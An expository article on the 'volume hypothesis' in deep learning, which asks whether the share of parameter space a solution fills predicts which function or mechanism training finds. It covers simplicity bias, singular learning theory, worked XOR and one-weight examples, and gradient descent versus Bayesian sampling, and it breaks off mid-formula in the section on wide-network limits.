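# Does parameter-space volume predict which algorithm a neural network learns?

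## Functions, mechanisms and volume in parameter space

The volume hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why training a neural network produces one solution rather than another. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the same training data. According to the hypothesis, the probability that training finds a particular solution is roughly proportional to how much of the space of possible settings that solution fills. Researchers introduced the hypothesis to explain why networks predict well on new data, but it also has implications for which algorithm a network learns when several would give the right answers.

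### Weights, loss and training

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Each setting of all N weights is a point in an N-dimensional parameter space. The loss at that point measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training set, and it is zero when they match exactly.

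Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights. Each step takes a small random batch of training examples, computes which direction in parameter space lowers the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with different seeds therefore start at different points and may end at different points.

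Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained a network with 269,722 weights on 50,000 small images. It fitted every training image and labelled 92% of new images correctly. A linear model with slightly more parameters also fitted every training image, but labelled only 49% of new images correctly.

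The same contrast can arise inside a single architecture. Huang and colleagues trained one network on photographs of house numbers in the ordinary way. They trained another from the same kind of starting weights, but added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of photographs. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but the first scored 97.1% on test images and the second 28.2%. The parameter space therefore contains solutions that generalize poorly as well as good ones, and something about ordinary training keeps it from reaching the poor ones.

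### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's weights the input-output function the network computes. The idea became prominent with *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Many weight settings can give the same function. For example, in a network whose units pass positive signals and block negative ones, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every output unchanged.

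"Function" here means what a network outputs on a stated set of inputs. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, worked with two-way classification and recorded each trained network as a string of zeros and ones, its labels on a test set. That makes functions countable, and it allows three definitions:

- The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. If the draw is uniform over some region, P(f) is the fraction of the region that computes f. With the bell-shaped distributions common in practice it is a weighted fraction.
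- The Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) is the probability of f among randomly drawn networks that fit the training set S. It equals P(f)/P(S) when f fits S and zero otherwise, where P(S) is the combined prior of all functions that fit.
- The optimiser probability P_SGD(f|S) is the share of training runs on S, from random starts, that end at f. Mingard and colleagues estimated it by training between 10,000 and a million networks and counting the strings.

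One could in principle obtain the posterior P_B without training, by sampling weights at random and discarding every network that makes a mistake on S. A gap between P_B and P_SGD therefore indicates what the optimiser contributes.

### The same answers by different procedures

A cashier giving change from a £20 note for a £13.60 bill can subtract £13.60 from £20, or count up from £13.60, adding 40p to reach £14 and £6 more to reach £20. Both methods give £6.40, and they agree on every bill. They compute the same function by different mechanisms, where a mechanism is the internal computation that produces the outputs. A customer who sees only the change cannot tell which method the cashier used.

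In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) deliberately built networks that do the same task using different procedures. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it and turned each into 100 different networks. Four of the procedures sort the list and check the result, and the other two count and look for duplicates. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so accuracy gave almost no indication of which procedure a network used.

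The number of mechanisms depends on the level of description. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) discuss two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, so 48 and 18 give remainders of 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6. The other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. The difference disappears on a simple machine that writes numbers as tally marks, where the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly. Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Identical outputs are too loose a test. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, gives the example of an efficient method for finding the lowest-weight network that connects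 a set of points and a brute-force search through every possible network, which return the same answers.

This difficulty also arises in research on neural networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Both place the numbers on a circle. The "Clock" then adds two angles, while the "Pizza" works from the average of two points. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accept that the circuits (the parts of the network that carry out the computation) can differ greatly, but treat them as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise proposes that the networks do not learn fundamentally different solutions. Such networks can share an algorithm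 at one level and differ at another. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by degree, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Their sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting procedures.

Any argument from volume depends on the level of description, because a mechanism has no definite volume until someone chooses that level. A coarser description merges regions of parameter space and adds up their volumes.

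Even when the level of description is fixed, it may be unclear which algorithm a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), then enumerated the possible explanations of it. Many different circuits inside the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Two rival algorithms also passed the standard causal test, which changes an intermediate value and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This was a toy case, chosen to make full enumeration possible, but it shows that a label such as "this network uses algorithm X" can depend on the test used as well as on the weights.

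### Three meanings of "volume"

The literature uses "volume", and often "basin", for at least three quantities.

The total volume of a function f is the amount of parameter space that the parameter-function map sends to f, counting every region, however scattered. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, write it as V(f) and equate it with the prior P(f). Total volume differs enormously between functions, partly because functions that impose more conditions on the weights have smaller volumes. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) argues this for a very simple network.

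Local volume is the size of the region around a trained network in which its behaviour or loss barely changes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines this region, called the neighbourhood, using a measured quantity and a threshold. The neighbourhood contains every point that can be reached by moving in a straight line from the trained network before the quantity reaches the threshold. The quantity can be the loss or a measure of how far the outputs have drifted from those of the original network. The second choice is stricter, because a network's behaviour can change a lot while its loss stays low.

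Claims about volume must also specify how it is measured. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that ordinary volume can be infinite, because one layer can be scaled up and the next scaled down indefinitely without changing the function. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by also measuring regions under the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, which assigns very little probability to very large weights.

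A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training ends at that solution. Most points in the basin may have a high loss and compute nothing useful. Whether a point belongs to the basin depends on where the optimiser goes from there, so different optimisers can have different basins on the same loss surface.

These are easy to confuse. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, use the proper dynamical definition of a basin of attraction and argue that good solutions have overwhelmingly larger basins than bad ones. They cannot measure a basin's volume directly, so they estimate it from the curvature of the loss at the bottom, reasoning that large basins often have flat floors. Huang and colleagues also write of landing in an "attraction basin", but they measure the nearby region with loss below 0.1, which they chose because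 they could compute its size.

Sliding between these meanings of "volume" can make the volume hypothesis true by definition. If training starts from a uniformly random point and involves no randomness afterwards, the share of runs that end at a solution is the same quantity as the share of starting space in its basin of attraction. Saying that training favours solutions with large basins then explains nothing. The hypothesis can be false only if "volume" means total or local volume, which can be defined without running the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues keep the terms separate and say they expect basins of attraction to be proportional to total volumes, to a first approximation.

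### A one-dimensional example

These quantities can differ even in a network with a single weight. Suppose the starting weight is equally likely to be anywhere between -4 and 4. The loss is zero on two intervals, A = [-3, -2.9] and B = [1, 2], which represent two mechanisms that fit the data equally well. Between the intervals the loss rises to a single peak at 0.5, and outside them it falls towards the nearer interval. Training moves the weight downhill in small steps.

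| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the zero-loss interval | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of the zero-loss volume | 9% | 91% |
| Starting weights that lead there | -4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 4 |
| Share of training runs | 56% | 44% |

Drawing weights at random until one fits would give a solution in A one time in eleven, or about 9% of the time. Gradient descent ends in A nine times in sixteen, because a long slope leads down to A's narrow valley. Moving the hilltop changes how often gradient descent ends in A without changing either volume. As the hilltop moves from just right of A to just left of B, A's share of the runs rises from about 14% to about 62%, so it stays above 9% for every position between the intervals.

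A mechanism can also have more total volume than another but less local volume. If eleven more intervals of width 0.1 used A's mechanism, its total volume would be 1.2, more than B's, but the local volume around any one of its networks would still be a tenth of B's. Fan and colleagues point out that in real networks, many small minima of one kind can together have more volume than a single large one.

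The noise in real SGD weakens the example because it can carry a run over a hilltop. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes runs that can move between competing valleys early in training but lose that ability as the surface flattens and the noise shrinks. A starting point therefore has a probability of reaching each solution, so the basins have no sharp edges.

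Dimension is probably the more important of the two. A region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume, and N may be in the millions. Mingard and colleagues found that the posterior probabilities of different functions can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Compared with ratios that large, the effect of the slopes' shape seems minor, and Zhang and colleagues base their expectation on this. But two mechanisms for the *same* function might differ in volume by far less, and then the slopes could determine which one the network learns, as they do in one dimension.

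### The question about mechanisms

Papers define the volume hypothesis differently. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) present it as the claim that networks would still predict well if, instead of using gradient descent, one guessed weights at random until some fit the training data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) take it to mean that, among weights with no training errors, those that predict well on new data fill a large volume. They note that this differs from the versions in Fan and colleagues and in Scherlis and Belrose, which concern the size of regions with low training loss. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version, in which training draws weights exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They prefer one in which volume governs which of several separate low-loss regions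 training reaches, but not exactly where in that region it ends up.

None of these versions mentions mechanisms. Extending the hypothesis to mechanisms requires fixing the architecture, the training set, the optimiser, the distribution of starting weights and a level of description. Let V(m) be the volume of weights that fit the data by mechanism m, and R(m) the share of training runs that end at such weights. The extended hypothesis is that R(m)/R(m′) is close to V(m)/V(m′) for mechanisms m and m′ with equal loss. A weaker claim is that the mechanism with more volume turns up more often. Both claims fail in the one-dimensional example.

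Evidence about functions does not by itself show whether volume predicts the mechanism, since P(f) adds together the volumes of all the mechanisms that compute f. Suppose random sampling gives f a posterior probability of 60%, with 50 percentage points from one mechanism and 10 from another. Training could also reach f in 60% of runs, but with the first mechanism in 10% of runs and the second in 50%. A comparison of outputs would still show perfect agreement. If the mechanisms disagree on some inputs outside the test set, adding those inputs turns them into separate functions and removes the problem. If they agree on every input, telling them apart requires examining the networks' internals.

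Volume is one of several possible explanations for which mechanism a network learns. In a LessWrong roundup of research on SGD, Quintin uses the usual general term, inductive biases, for whatever inclines training towards some models over others, and holds that these biases decide what kind of decision process a network implements when the data leave it open. Two other explanations are weight size and gradient signal. Training that penalises large weights should favour the mechanism that achieves a given result with the smallest weights. Training should also favour the mechanism whose parts receive a clear, consistent gradient from the loss early on. Volume, weight size and gradient signal can operate together. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) lists flat basins and clear gradients as separate influences towards the same kind of solution, and measures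 each separately. If the learned mechanism has the largest volume, the smallest weights and the clearest gradient signal, the result can't be used to distinguish between the three explanations.

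## Why some solutions fill more of parameter space

The volume hypothesis can explain the outcome of training only if solutions differ greatly in volume. The three main arguments for expecting such differences are based on data compression, the number of weights that a function leaves free, and the shape of the low-loss region.

### Description length

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* applies to neural networks a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for a broad class of procedures that turn many possible inputs into fewer outputs. For a network, the procedure is the parameter-function map, from weights to functions. The bound is

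P(f) ≤ 2^(-aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A function of seven binary inputs can be written as a list of 128 labels. A short program can produce a list of 128 zeros, but a list with no pattern needs a program of about 128 bits. No general method can compute K exactly, so researchers use the compressed size of the list instead.

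The constants a and b depend on the architecture and the compression method, but not on f. The first, a, sets how steeply the upper bound on probability falls as complexity rises. Dingle and colleagues estimate it by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible functions by the largest complexity among them, which usually gives a value between 0.1 and 10. The second, b, raises or lowers the whole bound, and they set it to zero by default. With a = 1 and b = 0, the bound is about one in a million for a function that takes 20 bits to describe and about 10^-36 for one that takes 120 bits.

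The bound follows from an argument about codes. If the weights are rounded so that there are finitely many settings, anyone who knows the architecture and the rounding can go through every setting and count how often each function occurs. They can then construct a code that gives common functions short codewords, as Morse code uses a single dot for E. An efficient code uses about log2(1/P(f)) bits for f, so a function with probability 1/1024 gets a codeword of 10 or 11 bits. Anyone who can reconstruct the code can recover f from its codeword, so the codeword is a description of f. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so K(f) is at most log2(1/P(f)) plus a constant, which rearranges to the bound.

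The argument works only if the architecture is simple. Otherwise, a complex function could have a short codeword because the architecture already contained it. Dingle and colleagues also require many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and a nonlinear map. The map should also not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π. A short program can generate those digits, but a compression algorithm finds no pattern in them and would overestimate their complexity.

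The result is only an upper bound, so although a function with a large volume must be simple, a simple function may still have a tiny volume. The code above gives a rare function a long codeword, but the function may have a much shorter description of another kind. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give an example in which the input is an RNA sequence and the output is the shape it folds into. Two shapes had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape contains several isolated bonds, which RNA does not form easily. Parity, the function that outputs whether the number of "on" bits is odd, is a similar case for neural networks.

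Such outputs can be numerous, but together they have little probability, because only unusually regular inputs can produce them and most inputs are irregular. The 2019 paper shows that outputs at least D bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1-D), up to a constant factor. For D = 10, that is roughly 0.2%.

The bound also does not prove that volumes differ, because it still holds when every function is equally likely (Louis, 2025, *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*). Some networks come close to this. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a "chaotic" regime in whose limit the prior P(f) becomes uniform, though practitioners do not normally use the settings that produce it. Whether ordinary networks have a strong bias therefore has to be tested by experiment, and sampling random weights shows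 that many do.

Even a strong simplicity bias need not make a simple outcome likely. *A brief note on simplicity bias* distinguishes the claim that each simple function is more probable than each complex one from the claim that a random draw will probably be simple. There may be so many complex functions that their combined probability is higher. With a = 1, their greater number can cancel out the bias. There are up to 2^k programs of length k, and each of their functions can have a probability of about 2^-k, so the upper bound allows roughly the same total probability at each level of complexity.

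### Weights that do not matter

Showing that a particular function has a large volume requires a lower bound on that volume, and redundancy among the weights provides one. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with strings of bits. Suppose a computer reads a 100-bit string as the description of a function, but stops at the first marker meaning "END". If a description takes 20 bits including the marker, the other 80 can have any values. So 2^80 strings give the same function, and a random string gives it with probability at least 2^-20. A description that uses all 100 bits corresponds to only one string. Short descriptions would lose their advantage if the rules allowed each valid description exactly once, with nothing after the marker.

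In a network, switching off a unit has the same effect as the marker. Consider a wide network with one hidden layer and no biases, where every weight takes one of Q values, including zero. Suppose a much narrower network computes f. The wide network also computes f if some of its hidden units copy the narrow network's units and all the others are switched off by an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of the switched-off units can then take any of the Q values without changing the function.

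With ten inputs and 100 hidden units, the wide network has 1,100 weights. Copying a network with two hidden units fixes those units' 20 incoming weights and all 100 outgoing weights, leaving 980 free. If Q = 4, the probability of f is at least 4^-120, or 2^-240, while any single setting of all the weights has probability 2^-2200. This lower bound includes only exact copies of one small network in one fixed position, so the true P(f) may be much higher.

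If someone draws weights at random until the network computes f, the expected number of draws is 1/P(f). A search that stops at the first network to fit the training data needs no more draws on average, since f itself fits. Buzaglo and colleagues use this to explain why such a search tends to find a function that predicts well. A function that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs fits N independent training examples with probability below 0.9^N, so the search is unlikely to return one unless it tries an enormous number of candidates. A large P(f) means it usually tries fewer.

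In the example above, the theorem requires about 1,800 training examples for a 95% chance that the network found by guessing is wrong on fewer than 10% of new inputs. A standard bound that treats all 1,100 weights as relevant requires about 15,300 examples. The search would still be hopeless in practice, because the expected number of draws is up to 2^240.

When weights can take any real value, a random weight has no chance of being exactly zero. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore also assume that the training examples lie some distance from the boundaries where the narrow network's units and output switch. Small errors in the copied weights, and small nonzero weights on the other units, then don't change how the network labels the training examples.

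*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) makes a similar argument about random trees of AND and OR gates. Let L be the number of gates in the smallest tree that computes f, and n the number of input variables. The expected number of random trees needed to get f is at most 4(8n)^L. With ten variables, the bound is 320 draws for a function needing one gate and about 13 billion for one needing five. Berchenko emphasises the difference between building a function at random in this way and choosing one uniformly from all functions. There are 2^1024 functions of ten binary variables, so choosing uniformly would take about that many draws to get either function.

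The lower bound on a solution's volume depends on the architecture as well as the function. In a deeper network, silencing a unit means setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit an extra scaling factor greatly raises the lower bound, because setting that one factor to zero silences the unit. From arguments of this kind, Pakman and colleagues conclude that the large volume of solutions that generalize is a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation.

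### How fast low-loss volume shrinks

Both arguments treat a function's volume as a single number. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how volume changes near a solution as the permitted loss changes. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. For small c,

V(c) ~ c^λ

up to a constant and sometimes a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. When λ is lower, volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance c becomes stricter, so more of it remains at small c.

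An example with a single weight w shows the effect. If the loss is w^2, it is below c when w is between -c^(1/2) and c^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w^4, the limits are -c^(1/4) and c^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Both losses have one minimum, at zero, but when c = 0.0001, the low-loss interval is 0.02 wide for the first and 0.2 wide for the second.

With more weights, the simplest case is a solution that must satisfy d independent constraints. If the loss is the squared error, the weights can miss each constraint by about c^(1/2), and moving in the remaining directions does not change the loss. The volume is therefore proportional to c^(d/2), so λ = d/2, and twice the learning coefficient acts as a count of the parameters that affect the loss. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the theory to measure how broad a basin is and to define an effective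 parameter count.

The learning coefficient also determines how a Bayesian posterior divides its probability between regions. The posterior here is a softer one than P_B(f|S), which excludes any network that makes a mistake. With n training examples, it multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by e^(-n × loss). Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above a region's minimum L therefore contribute almost nothing. The region's total is roughly e^(-nL) times V(1/n), or e^(-nL) n^(-λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

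F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Its first term penalises a poor fit, and its second penalises a small volume. Suppose one region has L = 0.01 and λ = 10, while another fits perfectly but has λ = 20. The less accurate region has more posterior probability, because of its larger volume, until there are about 9,100 examples, after which the accurate region has more. If two regions fit equally well, the first term cancels, and the region with the lower λ has more posterior probability once n is large enough.

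### Counting free directions

For a trained network, one can get a rough idea of λ by counting the directions in which the weights can move without changing any training output. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, gives a limit on that number. For each training input, take the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, which Hebbar calls the behavioural gradient. It points in the direction that changes this output fastest. A movement that stays within the zero-loss set changes none of the outputs, so it must be perpendicular to all of these gradients. If the network has N weights and the gradients span r independent directions, then

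dimension of the zero-loss set ≤ N - r

The number r is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the behavioural gradients. With k training inputs, r is at most k, and it falls below k when some gradients are linear combinations of others. Hebbar attributes this drop in rank to information loss. If two inputs produce identical activity at some layer, the network can no longer distinguish them after that layer, and the gradients for the two inputs are identical with respect to all later weights.

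The zero-loss set can have a lower dimension than the bound allows. For example, a network with a single weight w, output w^2 and target zero has zero gradient at w = 0. There r = 0, so the bound allows a one-dimensional zero-loss set, but the set is a single point. The squared error is w^4, the second loss in the one-weight example, and its λ of 1/4 reflects extra flatness that counting dimensions doesn't capture.

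Hebbar expected that, other things being equal, training would reach a zero-loss set of higher dimension from a larger part of parameter space, and so would favour it. This infers the size of a solution's basin of attraction from the geometry around the solution, and the inference may fail. In the discussion under the post, Hebbar lists three things that dimension doesn't capture: how many separate zero-loss sets there are, how wide they are in the other directions, and how far they lie from the origin.

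### Two mechanisms for one function

Under the geometric argument, two mechanisms for the same function can have different volumes. "Exclusive or" (XOR) is simple enough to show this by hand. A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute it with nine parameters: two incoming weights, a bias, and an outgoing weight for each hidden unit, plus one output bias. A ReLU adds its bias to its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit "fires" when its output is positive.

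In mechanism A, each unit fires on one of the two mixed inputs, and the network adds the results. In mechanism B, one unit fires whenever any bit is on, and the other fires only when both bits are on, cancelling the first.

| Input bits | Correct output | Units that fire in A | Units that fire in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1, 0 | 1 | unit 1 | unit 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | unit 2 | unit 1 |
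| 1, 1 | 0 | none | units 1 and 2 |

Mechanism A must satisfy three equations. The output bias must be 0, which gives the right answer on both 0,0 and 1,1. Unit 1 must contribute exactly 1 on the input 1,0, and unit 2 must contribute exactly 1 on 0,1. The other requirements are inequalities that keep each unit's output at 0 on the other three inputs, and a range of weights can satisfy them. For example, unit 1 could have incoming weights of 2 and -2, a bias of -1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Changing the -2 to -3 has no effect on any of the network's four outputs.

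Mechanism B has to satisfy four constraints. The output bias must again be 0. Unit 1 must contribute 1 on input (1,0) and 1 on input (0,1), so its two incoming weights must be equal. On input (1,1), unit 2 must exactly cancel unit 1. Changing one of unit 1's incoming weights now makes two of the outputs wrong.

The zero-loss set therefore has six dimensions for A and five for B. Hebbar's bound gives the same numbers. In A, no unit fires on (0,0) or (1,1), so these inputs have the same behavioural gradient and the rank is 3. In B, the hidden units respond to them differently, and the rank is 4. With squared error, λ is 3/2 for A and 2 for B.

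The ratio of A's low-loss volume to B's is then proportional to c^(3/2)/c^2, or c^(-1/2). Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance multiplies the ratio by ten. Suppose, for illustration, that the two volumes are equal at c = 0.01:

| Tolerance c | Volume of A relative to B | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 99% |

The real starting ratio depends on the distribution of the weights and on how much room the inequalities leave. If B starts with enough more volume than A, it can still have more at every tolerance that training reaches in practice. The growth of A's share is a prediction from counting constraints, not a result about training, and there is some evidence against using it to forecast which solution a network learns. In an early update to *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar reported that dimension was not very predictive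 of the solution found in networks of a similar size, with about 20 parameters and four training examples.

The other two arguments can't distinguish A from B. A and B compute the same function, so the coding bound only limits their combined volume. The redundancy argument gives a lower bound on volume by counting copies of a small network inside a larger one, and this bound is the same for A and B because both use two units and nine parameters. Both arguments concern functions, whereas the learning coefficient is a property of a region of parameter space and can differ between mechanisms.

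Different solutions can also have the same λ. A network can compute XOR with an output bias of 1 and two units, one that fires only on (0,0) and one that fires only on (1,1), each subtracting 1 from the output. This solution imposes three constraints, as A does, so its λ is also 3/2. The relative volume of the two solutions then depends on the constants that the scaling law leaves out.

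## What is proved about gradient descent and volume

Differences in volume matter only if they affect which solution training finds. Gradient descent provably samples solutions in proportion to volume in linear models, but provably does not in several other simplified settings.

### An exact result for linear models

Gradient descent can train a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results, so that its final weights are an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. This holds if the model has more weights than training examples, the labels contain no noise, the starting weights are drawn independently from one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, and gradient descent on the squared error runs until the model fits the data exactly. The posterior here is the starting distribution restricted to weights that fit the data. Lyle, Schut and colleagues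 (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, credit this result to Matthews and colleagues (2017).

The proof splits the weight vector into two parts. One lies in the span of the training inputs, meaning it is a sum of scaled training inputs. The other is perpendicular to all the training inputs, so it has no effect on the model's outputs on them.

- Only one vector in the span gives the right outputs, so the data completely determine that part of the weights.
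- The gradient of the squared error is always a combination of training inputs. As *Fit without fear* (2021) explains, gradient descent can therefore move the weights only within the span. It finds the required vector there and, as *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) also notes, leaves the perpendicular part at its starting value.
- A Gaussian with equal spread in every direction makes the two parts independent. Keeping only the weights that fit therefore fixes the part in the span and leaves the perpendicular part with its starting distribution.

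Gradient descent and the posterior thus combine the same fixed part with the same random part.

For example, suppose the model is y = w1x1 + w2x2, every training example has x1 = x2, and the correct output is always 2x1. The model fits whenever w1 + w2 = 2. Both weights have the same gradient, so training changes them by equal amounts and w1 - w2 stays constant. A run that starts at (0.5, -0.3) ends at (1.4, 0.6). If the starting weights have variance 1, then w1 ends with mean 1 and variance 1/2. Drawing pairs of weights at random and keeping those that sum to 2 gives the same distribution. With either method, about 8% of the solutions have w1 above 2 and w2 below zero.

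These solutions rely on the two features to different degrees, and they give different outputs on inputs where x1 and x2 differ. In this model, volume correctly predicts how often training will find a solution that relies mainly on x1, mainly on x2, or on both.

The result depends on both weights starting with the same variance. If w1 starts with variance 4 and w2 with variance 1, the posterior mean of w1 is 1.6, but gradient descent still divides the correction equally and gives a mean of 1. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a general formula for a posterior sample, in which the prior variances scale the correction to the starting weights. Plain gradient descent does not scale the correction this way. The training procedure must also change if the labels are noisy. Lyle and colleagues describe a version that adds random noise to the labels and penalises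 distance from the starting weights.

### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics can sample the posterior of a nonlinear network too. Each step moves the weights down the gradient and then adds a random Gaussian kick with the same variance in every direction. For a step size ε and N training examples, Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the step as

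change in w = -(ε/N) × (gradient of C) + noise with variance 2ε/N

C is the total loss over the training set plus a penalty on large weights, which represents the prior. If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the probability density at w becomes the posterior density, which is proportional to e^(-C(w)). The probability that the run is in a particular valley is then proportional to the integral of e^(-C) over that valley.

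In the earlier one-dimensional example, a long Langevin run would spend about 9% of its time in the narrow interval A and 91% in the wide interval B, provided the loss rises steeply outside them. Moving the hilltop would not change these percentages, because the run would cross it many times in each direction.

Those crossings make the method very slow. The time to cross a barrier of height ΔC grows roughly as e^ΔC, and C is a sum over all training examples. With 50,000 examples, a barrier of only 0.01 in average loss has a height of 500 in C, which multiplies the crossing time by about 10^217. Real networks may have easier routes between valleys, but Scherlis and Belrose still describe the time required as unrealistically long.

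Random batches also make ordinary SGD noisy. Smith and Le calculate the strength of this noise as about εN/B, where B is the batch size. In practice, the noise varies with direction and position. If its variance were the same in every direction and at every point, SGD would be a form of Langevin dynamics, with a long-run density proportional to e^(-C/T) and a "temperature" T proportional to the noise strength.

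Smith and Le propose that the noise in stochastic gradient descent drives training towards broad minima. In a network with 800 hidden units, they found that test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size, and that the best batch size rose in proportion to the step size, as their theory predicted. This suggests that noise affects which solution training finds, but not that the probability of finding a solution is proportional to its volume.

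### The quadratic bowl

Scherlis and Belrose use a simple calculation to show how gradient descent without added noise departs from the posterior. Suppose the loss near a minimum is

L = ½θᵀHθ

where θ is the displacement from the minimum and H is a matrix of curvatures. Along a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with very small steps shrinks the displacement by a factor of e^(-ht) after time t. If the starting points have variance 1 in every direction, the variance of the runs at time t is e^(-2ht), or exp(-2Ht) for all directions together. The posterior has a density proportional to e^(-L), and under a broad prior its variance is 1/h, or H^(-1) for all directions together.

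| | Direction with curvature 1 | Direction with curvature 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Variance of runs at t = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.000045 | 8,100 |
| Variance of runs at t = 1 | 0.14 | 0.000000002 | 66 million |

The posterior spread is constant, whereas the runs keep closing in on the minimum, much faster along the steep direction. Adding equal noise in every direction makes the runs' distribution match the posterior again. But the noise in real SGD tends to be stronger in steep directions. If its variance is proportional to the curvature, the stronger noise cancels the stronger pull toward the minimum, and the runs settle into an equal spread in both directions.

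The result for linear models is consistent with this. Its posterior includes only parameters with zero error, so it has zero spread in curved directions and keeps the starting spread in flat ones. The formula exp(-2Ht) approaches the same values as t grows. The mismatch appears when the posterior also includes parameters with some loss, as in singular learning theory.

Within a single basin (a separate low-loss region), the mismatch affects only how runs are spread around the minimum. Scherlis and Belrose therefore suggest that proportionality may hold between basins but not within them.

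They also endorse a weaker version, based on an identity that holds for any training method. For two low-loss regions A and B,

log(P(A)/P(B)) = log(volume ratio) + log(density ratio)

P(A) is the probability that training ends in region A, and the density of A is P(A) divided by A's volume. The weaker claim is that the volume term is larger than the density term. It fails in the one-dimensional example, where A has a tenth of B's volume but about 13 times its density, so training ends in A more often. The far larger volume ratios in real networks would make such a reversal harder, but nobody has proved that it can't happen. Scherlis and Belrose offer the claim as a hypothesis.

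### Two limits of very wide networks

Theorists can also calculate the outcome of training when a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide. They use one limit for random networks and another for trained networks.

With random weights, each output of a wide network is a sum of many small random contributions. By the central limit theorem, the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. This is the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP. The function K(x, x′), the average product of the outputs on x and x′, describes it completely. Restricting the process to functions that fit the training data gives the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, so experimenters use the NNGP to approximate P_B.

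The other limit describes training. The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), measures how much a gradient step on input x changes the output on x′. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that if the loss is the squared error and the learning rate is small enough, a sufficiently wide network behaves throughout training almost exactly like a model that is linear in its weights. This linear model's features are the gradients of the network's output at the starting weights, and the kernel stays constant.

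It might seem that the exact result for linear models should now apply, but it generally doesn't. Suppose there is one training example, with input x and label y, and let f0 be the function that the network computes before training. After training, its output on a new input x′ is

f0(x′) + r(y - f0(x))

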